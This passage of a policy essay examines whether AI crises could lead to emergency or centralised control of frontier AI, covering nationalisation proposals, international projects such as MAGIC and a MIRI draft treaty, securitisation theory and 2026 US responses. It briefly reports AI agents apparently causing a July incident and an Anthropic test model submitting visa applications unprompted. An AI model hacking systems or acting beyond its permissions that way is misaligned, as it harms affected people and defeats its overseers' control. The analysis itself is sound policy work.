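Their later work explains more clearly how restriction grows. In May 2026 they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks that AI's dangers emerge in ways even its developers cannot foresee and that this justifies extraordinary government action. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, gives three marks of such action: it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens companies for what other people might do with their products, and bypasses the normal process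 of government. Nuclear controls had a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium, and states didn't have to rebuild the system every few years. AI has no equally firm bottleneck, they argue, so a state that relied on restriction would move from restricting chips to restricting open models, then paid access and research, and start again when the next dangerous technology arrived.

Instead, they want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing in hospitals, schools and power grids, reward people who report software flaws, and improve screening of synthetic DNA orders. They point out that automated tools have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years. These tools were free to everyone, and defenders got most of the benefit.

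Speed is the main difficulty. A hospital with old computers and no security staff won't repair its systems in four months, or even seven, and officials in the week after an attack will want something that works immediately. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They also expect policymakers who don't invest in resilience to be forced into extraordinary measures, and they call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. So although they argue for dispersed control, they predict much the same outcome as Leicht for a country that neglects their advice.

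In September Narayanan also said he would regulate fully closed-loop self-improvement, where AI systems develop their successors without people. He thinks this is a better target for rules than computing thresholds, and that the human bottleneck in AI research helps people stay in control. Such a rule would not restrict published models, but enforcing it would require someone to inspect the laboratories.

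### How many bodies could obstruct

Many separate bodies would have to cooperate with emergency control of AI, or at least not object to it. Congress controls the money, courts can suspend an order, and states write much of the law that governs laboratories, including California's law on non-competes. Investors can make a seizure ruinously expensive, though they cannot forbid it. Allied governments matter too, because the most advanced chips come from TSMC in Taiwan and the machines that print them come from ASML in the Netherlands. An ally can also weaken the secrecy on which Leicht thinks control would rest. AISI tests leading closed models and publishes some of its findings, so American officials are not the only ones who know what those models can do. But AISI depends on the companies for access, and Washington could press them to end it.

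Such obstruction has worked before. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on sharing any bomb-making instructions online, but the version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The government also imposed export controls on encryption, proposed back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Kapoor and Narayanan credit court rulings and executive decisions with ending the export controls, whereas Leicht credits the technology. If he is right, the episode is weak evidence about data centres, which a government can find and guard. States have also handed back industries that they took over in wartime, although those emergencies had a recognisable end. Kapoor and Narayanan also give a counterexample, in which bombings after the invention of dynamite led to wider FBI surveillance that Americans accepted.

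The number of possible vetoes can also push a president towards acting alone. Kapoor and Narayanan write that veto points accumulated over decades have made the American government bad at ordinary policy, which is why unilateral action looks attractive. An executive order needs one signature, while a programme to secure every hospital needs legislation, money and several agencies working together. A Congress too divided to authorise a takeover may also be too divided to repeal one. Divided power is therefore most effective at preventing concentration when the president needs permission to act, and much less effective when opponents need a majority to undo what he has already done.

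### An administration that needs the investment

Clayton's remark about not holding developers back and September's voluntary accord also suggest that the current administration does not want control. Both fit the economic incentives. Epoch AI finds that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, and jhallard argues that a single nationalisation would make investors reprice the entire sector. A president who takes credit for the boom would put it at risk by nationalising a developer.

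The statements are weak evidence, because an administration that feared the market's reaction would say the same thing whatever it planned. They also date from before any catastrophe. In November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted Congress to rein in the laboratories, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to a warning from Meta's chief AI officer, and nobody had yet been hurt. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns that a backlash could produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. After an attack with many victims, inaction might hurt a president more than a fall in the stock market would.

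Economic dependence could lead to government control. In jhallard's scenario, the government rescues Anthropic because the company's failure would hurt the cloud companies that hold its contracts, and through them the wider economy. It attaches conditions to the rescue, as lenders do, though it doesn't set out to own the company. If an AI crisis also frightened investors, an administration might guarantee a laboratory's debts and choose part of its board even if it had no wish to run the company.

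## The case for a single public authority over frontier AI

Spencer Ackerman, an American journalist who covers national security, wants the government to take over the AI companies without bailing them out. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), his column of 30 October, he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with a few oligarchs. After some readers took this for a bailout plan, he replied on 2 November, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act against them. He also distrusts the regulation that the companies propose. By his account, a bill that Anthropic is promoting would have regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage.

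Other proposals for public ownership would keep the existing companies. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a hostile account of Senator Bernie Sanders's plan, describes a one-off 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would vote those shares, hold board seats and block decisions it judged bad for citizens. Adam Thierer, who opposes public stakes, writes in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that some Trump officials have reportedly held early talks about them with OpenAI and Anthropic. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had long thought advanced AI might be better as a government project, though he considered such a project unlikely. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s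 worst nightmare* (2026) reports that Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, doubts the laboratories' motives and thinks they want the state to relieve them of lawsuits and steady their finances.

Confiscation would give one government the power both to stop frontier AI and to use it. Ackerman worries that the industry is embedding itself in the security state, but the Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president, who already commands the security agencies. Nationalising the American industry also wouldn't end its race with China's.

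### One laboratory for the world

A developer that slows down alone falls behind, so even one that fears the technology has a reason to carry on. The same is true of countries. Plans for an international authority try to end this race. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task.

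In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single institution with the exclusive right to train models above a set amount of computing. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people. They suggest a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations by a computer. That limit was low even then, since training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. National regulators would supervise training runs somewhat below the limit.

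Member states would order cloud companies to refuse larger training runs and would check on one another. Later they would keep a directory of advanced chips and stop selling chips, designs and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement. Existing companies could go on making narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or catch fraud, but would have to stop developing frontier AI.

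MAGIC would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as the best existing ones, and would build more capable ones only if that worked. It would share the benefits among its members, starting with scientific results. Its researchers would work in separate groups under constant security checks, face prison for leaking secrets, and sign contracts barring them from similar work elsewhere. These restrictions partly address jhallard's point that researchers would walk out of a seized laboratory. They could still resign from MAGIC, but no competitor could hire them to do the same work, so they would have much less leverage.

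Hausenloy and colleagues specify no board or voting rule, a serious gap in a plan for a monopoly. *Taking control* (2023), by Miotti and Wasil, says that MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI. That would depend on who voted, which countries' citizens could remove them, and whether anyone could dismiss the director.

Miotti later led work on *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI. Its first phase would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The next would create international institutions strong enough to withstand rogue developers and rivalry between states. Scientists would then work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control. The plan therefore postpones the most powerful systems until an institution exists to oversee them, whereas MAGIC would start with the laboratory.

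### A limit without an exception

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid any laboratory from doing a training run over 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Even some openly published models exceed the limit. DeepSeek-R1, from China, took about four times as much computing as the limit allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. Companies could keep running the models they already had and build specialised ones, such as software for self-driving cars, but they could not train successors to their best general models.

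An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Other states with influence over AI might join later. Scher and colleagues want as few parties as possible to have a say in amendments, so that the rules can change quickly when the technology does.

Most of the checking concerns chips. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing ones through supply records, power use and whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second in training, so a hidden cluster of 16 would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24 FLOP but only about a week to pass the lower limit of 10^22.

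Counting chips would not be enough for long, because better methods let developers build an equally capable model with less computing. Scher and colleagues put the saving at a factor of three each year. If L is today's limit, the limit that would hold capability steady after t years is:

L(t) = L / 3^t

At that rate, the 16-chip allowance would have to shrink to a single chip after about two and a half years. If MAGIC's limit of 10^24 FLOP stayed fixed from October 2023, then three years later it would allow models about as good as those that had once needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than GPT-4 took. An authority must therefore either keep lowering the limit, and eventually inspect ordinary computers, or restrict research into better methods. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit, while Scher and colleagues would restrict research, which they expect would affect only thousands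 or tens of thousands of people with the right skills. Under their plan, governments would interview these people and protect coworkers who reported them.

Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse such a system, but think the alternative is worse. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they argue, between one and ten people may end up controlling the most powerful technology in the world. Under their treaty, nobody would have a superintelligence. The draft gives the Council the power to stop development, but not the use of a better model than anyone else has. This is an advantage over MAGIC, though perhaps a temporary one, because the conditions they suggest for lifting the ban include a globally monitored development project.

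### A project for America and its allies

Belfield (2024) proposes a slower route to a single project in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He begins with rules that governments already have or are considering, such as notice of large training runs, better protection for model weights and safety tests before release. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would then check each country's rules. Countries that failed its inspections could not import the most advanced chips.

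The last institution he proposes is a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies to carry out frontier training runs. He defines frontier runs as those larger than any before, which in 2024 meant above 10^26 FLOP. The partnership would start with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries. Existing companies would join the project as partners instead of losing their business to it.

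Belfield's case depends on the cost of training and the small number of chip suppliers. He expected that by 2030 the largest training run might need 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 and as much electricity as a city of a million people, which only the richest companies and states could afford. Many steps in making advanced chips also depend on one to three companies, while each item on the international list of sensitive nuclear goods has at least six makers. Chip supply is still concentrated, but cost has done less to push companies together, because the largest cloud companies have so far been able to pay and continue to compete.

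Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* also tentatively favours a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. A fuller version, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, compares this coalition with the alternatives. The coalition would be more feasible than a United Nations project and less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council, but less legitimate and less likely to include China. Compared with regulated private companies, it might race less and guard its secrets better, but it might also concentrate power and innovate less.

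### Why these plans wait for a crisis

Belfield thinks his institutions could grow out of existing ones over years or decades. The more drastic plans have no such path. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they offer a staged version that starts with transparency and measures to build trust.

Wilkinson and colleagues explain the deadlock over an AI treaty. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them under its own laws, so it would gain little from a treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would reveal its model weights and training methods to outsiders. Countries without frontier laboratories fear losing access to the technology if they press for strict rules, and international bodies have little power to enforce rules against the United States or China.

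The Chatham House researchers think a crisis could briefly make these objections seem less important than the consequences of doing nothing. They therefore want governments to prepare treaty texts in advance, in separate parts that negotiators can adopt quickly, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks. In their view, national safety institutes should have a formal emergency role before a crisis begins, and governments should decide beforehand which events trigger emergency decisions and how those decisions remain democratically accountable. They cite the disjointed international response to COVID-19 as a warning.

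Several texts already exist. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a worldwide ban on dangerous AI development and borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The MIRI draft includes full articles but leaves many details for later annexes. Wilkinson and colleagues don't ask for a single authority, and their advice also applies to a treaty that only sets up inspections. But negotiators with a few weeks to act will probably start from whatever text is finished, and a monopoly is very different from a ban once it is in force. If they started from MAGIC, they would also have to write its missing voting rules in the days after an attack, when governments would be frightened and the strongest countries would be best placed to insist on their terms.

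### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, less than eight months after the shock of Hiroshima, a committee under the American official Dean Acheson and a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. The advisers doubted that inspectors could stop governments from cheating, so they wanted the authority to do the dangerous work itself, as MAGIC would. Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented a revised version of the plan to the United Nations that June.

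The Baruch plan failed mainly because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over who should give something up first. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own bomb programme. The Soviet Union proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons before settling the inspections. Baruch had also insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation, and the Soviet government expected America's friends to outvote it. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. Stalin had already begun a crash programme to build a bomb, which the Soviet Union tested in 1949, and he might well have refused any offer that left him without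 one.

An AI treaty would face a similar dispute. A ban on larger training runs leaves existing models in use, so the country that is ahead at signing keeps the better models. Scher and colleagues see this as the United States giving up its lead, but Chinese negotiators could see it as China agreeing to stay second. China's objection to showing outsiders its weights also resembles the Soviet objection to inspectors. The MIRI draft avoids Baruch's mistake over the veto because a council of two cannot outvote either member, but such a council could hardly punish either member for cheating.

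### Concentration inside the project

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a national race to superintelligence using its supporters' own assumption that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true, the paper argues, the people who controlled the system would gain comparable power over their own country, probably more than democratic checks could contain. A race would also force the project to work quickly and in secret, without public input, and might provoke a rival to attack the data centres before the project finished. The winner might also lose control of the system it built.

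They conclude that the two powers are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers joint restraint to racing but will race if it expects the other to. An example with invented payoffs shows how this differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone, and let p be the chance that the other side holds back. If racing alone is worth 2, then:

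holding back = 3p
racing = 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1

Holding back is better whenever p, the probability that the other side also holds back, is above one half, so inspections that make each side reasonably confident in the other can end the race. If racing alone is worth 4, as in a prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff from racing is 3p + 1, which is always more than the 3p from holding back, so racing is better however confident each side is. Whether inspections can end the race therefore depends on whether leaders believe that winning would be worse for them than joint restraint, and a leader who expected to control the system personally might not believe that.

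Katzke and Futerman make a strong case against nationalisation and for a verified agreement to hold back. Their argument also counts against MAGIC. If a superintelligence gives its controllers power over one country, an international project that built one would give the project's controllers power over every member country.

Thierer's objection is economic as well as political. He sees markets as a way to discover what works, and expects that if the government owned AI companies, officials would instead decide which firms deserve support and which technical ideas get built. He also sees dangers to free speech, and prefers broad taxes and general regulation. Hausenloy and colleagues concede part of this, since they expect many separate groups to make faster progress on safety than one institution would. But they want progress towards more powerful systems to be slow. Thierer's argument is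 therefore more effective against Sanders, who wants the public to share in the industry's success, than against people who think the industry is heading for disaster.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no side on whether the American government should centralise AI development, but proposes safeguards in case it does. A board of technical experts, with binding authority from Congress, would approve or refuse new training runs and any wider permissions for the AI systems. Both leaders and technical staff could call an emergency pause. The people who measured risks would be separate from those who managed them. Staff could also raise objections through a representative who kept their names secret, and the project would have to record and resolve them. For urgent warnings, the paper points to an American intelligence system that, in its first year,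 cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

These measures would probably help most against accidents and haste. She includes internal power grabs among the emergencies to plan for, but assigns the planning to the division that also tracks foreign adversaries. Her board would consist of people who can judge technical risk, and a president who used an approved model to watch opponents might not need a new training run. He could also claim the right to dismiss board members under the unitary executive theory that Rozenshtein describes. Congress could pass a law to protect them, but the courts would have to uphold it and the project's staff would have to obey the courts.

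### Whether a multinational board prevents capture

A board of several governments removes one of these weaknesses, because no president could dismiss all its members. How much more it prevents depends on its voting rule. Suppose, as an invented example, that each government has a 30% chance of supporting some abusive use of the project's AI, independently of the others. A single government in charge would then go ahead 30% of the time. With a five-member board, the chance of approval would be about 16% if a majority were enough and about 0.2% if all five had to agree.

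The calculation overstates how well the board would work after an attack, when members would share the same fear and perhaps the same intelligence reports, so their votes would not be independent. Five governments might all agree to use the project's AI to watch their own citizens, since none of them would lose by it. Requiring unanimity also makes it hard to stop anything that has already started. The rule could instead require all members to approve a new use but let any one member halt it. A member could then threaten a halt to extract concessions, though a needless halt would usually do less harm than an abusive use.

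Dividing the work among separate bodies may help more than adding members. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a treaty proposal that confines very high-risk AI to a joint laboratory, has a separate political council, scientific commission, monitoring agency, laboratory and body for settling disputes. Someone who captured the laboratory would still have to deal with inspectors who didn't work for it. But the division would offer little protection if the same two or three governments appointed the people in every body. The MIRI draft comes close to this problem, because the United States and China would govern the treaty, carry out much of the verification themselves and have the most chips to hide.

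A multinational board protects its members from one another better than it protects everyone else from them. Under any of these plans, countries outside the inner group would depend on promises of access and shared benefits that they could do little to enforce.

### If the host country takes the building

Votes also matter only while the host country respects them. Acheson and Lilienthal's group considered this risk in 1946 and proposed spreading the atomic plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would be warned and would still have their own. Hausenloy and colleagues prefer one heavily guarded site in a neutral country such as Singapore, though they allow for a network of fewer than ten laboratories.

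A single site is easier to guard against thieves, but a host country that seized it would gain far more than a government gains by seizing a company today. Openly published models now trail the best closed ones by months. If MAGIC had worked as intended, everyone else would have stopped at the limit years earlier, and the host would hold the weights, the chips and perhaps the staff of the only advanced project. Singapore would be vulnerable to pressure from larger countries and would need foreign chips to replace its own as they aged. The United States would be much harder to coerce, so the danger is greater under Belfield's partnership if its main data centres are American.

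The United States has broken up a joint project of this kind before. British and Canadian scientists worked on the wartime atomic bomb, and Washington had agreed to keep sharing the results with Britain. In August 1946, two months after Baruch presented his plan, Truman signed a law that cut off most of that cooperation. Britain had no way to enforce the agreements and built its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Under Belfield's plan, an ally would find it harder to follow Britain's example, because it would have given up its separate frontier projects and would need American approval for many of its chips.

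The allies could reduce the risk by keeping complete copies of the weights, and enough chips to run them, in several countries. But each copy would be another target for thieves, and each host could use the models without permission. Under the MIRI draft, a host would have no secret superintelligence to seize, but it could expel the inspectors and start training on the chips in its monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues accept that other countries might then have little time to react. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could give those countries a decade or more of warning, but the plan leaves this out so that people can keep using existing AI.

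## Whether an AI incident leads to exceptional politics

Leicht expects shocks to tighten government control over AI, while people who draft treaties hope that a shock will end the deadlock between states. Both expectations depend on the same first step, in which a crisis leads to measures outside normal procedure. Political scientists have studied this step since the 1990s. The months after the July incident at Hugging Face show how one government reacted to an early warning.

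### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They asked why governments treat some dangers as matters of survival and leave others, which may kill more people, to ordinary budgets and laws. Their answer is that nothing is a security issue until people agree to handle it as one, which happens in a sequence:

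1. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, such as a state, an economy or the climate.
2. An audience accepts the claim. It may be a parliament, the voters or a circle of generals, depending on whose support the speaker needs.
3. The speaker breaks rules that would normally apply, for example by acting in secret, suspending rights or spending money without approval.

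Buzan and his colleagues call the declaration a securitising move, which succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim. If a president said after a long power cut that rogue models threatened the country's survival, but Congress and the public went on treating the power cut as a fault at the electricity company, AI would stay in ordinary politics. An issue counts as securitised once enough people accept the threat for an emergency measure to seem legitimate, even if the government never takes one. A country might therefore be ready to accept a takeover of its AI laboratories well before anyone attempted one.

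A claim is more likely to succeed if the speaker holds high office, describes a point of no return and a way to avoid it, and can point to something people already fear, such as tanks at a border. AI incidents often provide little that people already fear. In 2021 criminals locked the billing computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the operator shut it down, drivers queued for petrol and the White House stepped in. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians, which was technically harder, but the power came back within hours and the attack made little impression outside the security world. The July incident was more like the Ukrainian attack, because it alarmed specialists but didn't disrupt anyone's daily life.

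Critics have objected that securitization theory is vague about the audience a leader must persuade. Thierry Balzacq, in *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005), distinguished the moral support of the public from the formal consent of a body such as a parliament, since a leader may have one without the other. If only officials with clearances have seen the evidence about a frontier AI threat, they may be the only people a leader needs to persuade.

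Other critics doubt that security powers need a dramatic declaration. Didier Bigo, in *Security and Immigration* (2002), traced how European police and border officials came to treat migration as a security problem through their databases, statistics and daily routines, more than through speeches. Jef Huysmans, in *What's in an Act?* (2011), similarly drew attention to the "little security nothings" of routine data collection and software design. A classified benchmark or a phone call that delays a release would fit his description, and both could happen without a president declaring an AI emergency.

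The line between normal and exceptional politics is also less clear than the theory suggests, because legislatures write emergency powers into ordinary law. A president who uses these powers may get an unusual result without breaking any rule.

### A threat to the nation or to humanity

Whoever makes a declaration must also identify who is in danger, and scholars who apply the theory to AI have concentrated on this choice. Jinghan Zeng argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that Beijing presents AI as a matter of national security partly to speed up AI development by mobilising local governments, companies and researchers behind its plans. He also thought this could undermine China's own aims for the technology.

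In 2009, Buzan and Wæver extended their theory to threats that reach beyond one country, an extension they called macrosecuritisation. Nathan Sears used the idea in *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023) to ask why states so often fail to treat dangers to all of humanity as emergencies. He argued that the outcome depends mostly on whether the great powers agree, because rivals tend to go back to treating a shared danger as a national one.

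The two descriptions suggest different remedies. If AI threatens the nation, the danger is a rival's progress, and the government's obvious response is to get ahead through secrecy, subsidies and military adoption. If AI threatens humanity, a country's own progress is dangerous too, and the response is joint restraint. After the same accident, a government that held the first view might pool its companies' compute and speed up, while one that held the second might propose a limit to its rival.

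Describing AI as a threat to everyone makes a race less likely, but it doesn't ensure that control stays dispersed. Supporters of MAGIC, for example, cite the danger to humanity to argue for a monopoly. Appeals to national interest can also support joint restraint, as when Katzke and Futerman argue that a state that races may lose control of what it builds.

American officials have mostly spoken in terms of national advantage. In June, before the incident, Trump signed a memorandum directing the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping the systems controllable and the lines of accountability clear, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, said in October that slowing down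 at home would not stop adversaries from advancing. No foreign government was behind the July incident, so officials did not have to speak of it in these terms.

### When a shock has led to a treaty

Four earlier shocks give some idea of when governments respond to a common danger with an agreement.

| Shock | Was the cause clear? | Did harm cross borders? | Did political interests align? | Was a remedy ready? | International result |
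|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | No | No | Mainly for domestic use | Voluntary safety reviews, no treaty |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Montreal Protocol in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two treaties within five months |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Pandemic Agreement in 2025, with weak enforcement |

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, released very little radiation and killed nobody at the time. American regulators tightened training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspection body. Other governments studied the accident but treated it as an American problem. Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it before Moscow acknowledged the accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already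 had experts and lawyers, and its members included both Cold War blocs, so it could draft treaties on early warning and mutual help within months of the accident.

The Montreal Protocol came more than a decade after scientists first warned about damage to the ozone layer in 1974. Industry resisted regulation for a decade. By the time researchers found the hole over Antarctica, the United Nations already had a negotiating framework and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. DuPont stood to gain from a ban on the old chemicals and stopped opposing one.

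COVID-19 did far more harm than the other three shocks combined, yet governments took more than three years to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement, and the United States stayed out. Governments argued over where the virus came from, and rich countries bought vaccines for their own citizens first. The World Health Organization already existed, but that was not enough when the main powers failed to cooperate.

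Clear attribution, cross-border harm, aligned interests, available remedies and a trusted institution therefore seem to matter more than the size of the disaster. Fukushima in 2011, for example, received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl and the same agency was available, but it produced only a non-binding action plan. But the evidence is thin. There are five overlapping conditions and only four hand-picked cases, so several other explanations would fit equally well.

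These conditions suggest that the July incident was unlikely to lead to a treaty. OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause within days of its alarm, but the harm was small and the governments that would have to agree are competing. A worse event might not lead to a treaty either. If someone used AI to design a virus, investigators might never prove that a model had helped, just as they still dispute the origin of COVID-19. People would also want AI to help find a vaccine, which would weaken any call to stop developing AI.

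These cases concern agreements between states, but a government needs much less to change its own policy. Three Mile Island changed American nuclear policy for decades, even though no radioactive release crossed a border and no foreign partner was involved. Evidence that AI shocks seldom produce treaties is therefore only weak evidence that they would seldom lead to emergency control within one country.

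### Sputnik

A shock can also speed up the thing that caused it. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The 84-kilogram metal sphere sent out radio beeps and hurt nobody, but the rocket that launched it showed that the Soviet Union could soon reach American cities with a warhead.

President Eisenhower had the most authority to declare an emergency, but he tried to calm the country. Newspapers and rival politicians declared the emergency instead, and Lyndon Johnson opened Senate hearings that November. Within a year the United States had founded a military research agency, ARPA, and a civilian space agency, NASA, and passed a law funding science, mathematics and language teaching. The alarm also strengthened a belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, although the United States soon had more of them.

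Sputnik shows that fear of a technology need not lead to restraint, and that a national scare need not put the whole response under security officials. Congress created NASA as a civilian agency by ordinary statute, although the armed forces kept their own missiles and reconnaissance satellites. The case is closest to a crisis in which a rival takes a sudden lead. It is a weaker guide to accidents at home, where the public can blame a domestic company and there may be no rival to overtake.

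### What followed the July incident

The White House's main public response came ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. On 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes. The companies promise internal controls that watch for dangerous abilities and for models that hack or get into systems unexpectedly. They also promise that an internal team will check that the controls work, an outside auditor will assess them, and an independent board committee will receive the reports.

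The accord's steps are voluntary, and its text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn them into law. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out that President Biden had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from similar companies in July and September 2023. Under the accord, findings are reported up to the company's own board. Kupor said he also wanted officials to be able to verify the results.

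On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The stated aim was to capture its promise and rapidly advancing capabilities, and governments do not usually describe a threat to their survival in those terms.

The Super Intelligence Force followed on 4 October, under Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* quotes its remit as including "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", but Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter on 15 October. The 120 days run from that date and end around 12 February 2027.

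Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that at that first meeting, the president's science advisers were asked to study AI risk, and no new laws or rules were discussed. The study will cover cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and control of the models themselves. David Sacks, whose objections had reportedly stopped the stronger draft of the June executive order, leads the study. The Force's leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility. Their first case was a minor one in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications.

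Both security and civilian officials lead its committees. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, leads the committee on reporting and response. He is to design the system laboratories will use to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Kupor leads on critical infrastructure. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), leads on law enforcement, and Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing.

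The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November, which includes the FBI and the National Security Division. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force's duties include coordinating AI cases across the department and protecting American leadership in AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and companies that break the law.

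The Force's latest output is a timetable, agreed at a meeting on 3 December with the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic). CNA reports that the companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will aim to meet by then to review compliance. In the same statement, the White House repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about encryption did not amount to an immediate and widespread threat, although the NSA had urged immediate upgrades that week.

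### The November elections and the new bills

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the elections of 3 November gave Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. The poll question combined AI with data centres, so some respondents may have been angry about electricity bills rather than worried about rogue agents.

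Democrats plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and members of both parties have formed a House caucus whose roles include responding rapidly when an AI system malfunctions. Congress may therefore get its own account of the next incident. It is less clear who will lead this work. Lau and colleagues relay reports that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take business from their committees. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) say they want the work done in public. They blame the Senate's nine closed AI forums of 2023 for leaving the press and public with little understanding of the bills that later stalled.

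Besides the AI Kill Switch Act from July, three serious bills were under consideration by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model, which would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

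The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest and is the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. The commerce secretary could order halts almost at once, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. This could be a problem if a crisis came in the meantime, because one official could stop a model before most of the rules meant to guide that power existed.

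A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. To override a presidential veto, they would need 67 senators and, if every member voted, 290 representatives, about 30 more than they have in the House.

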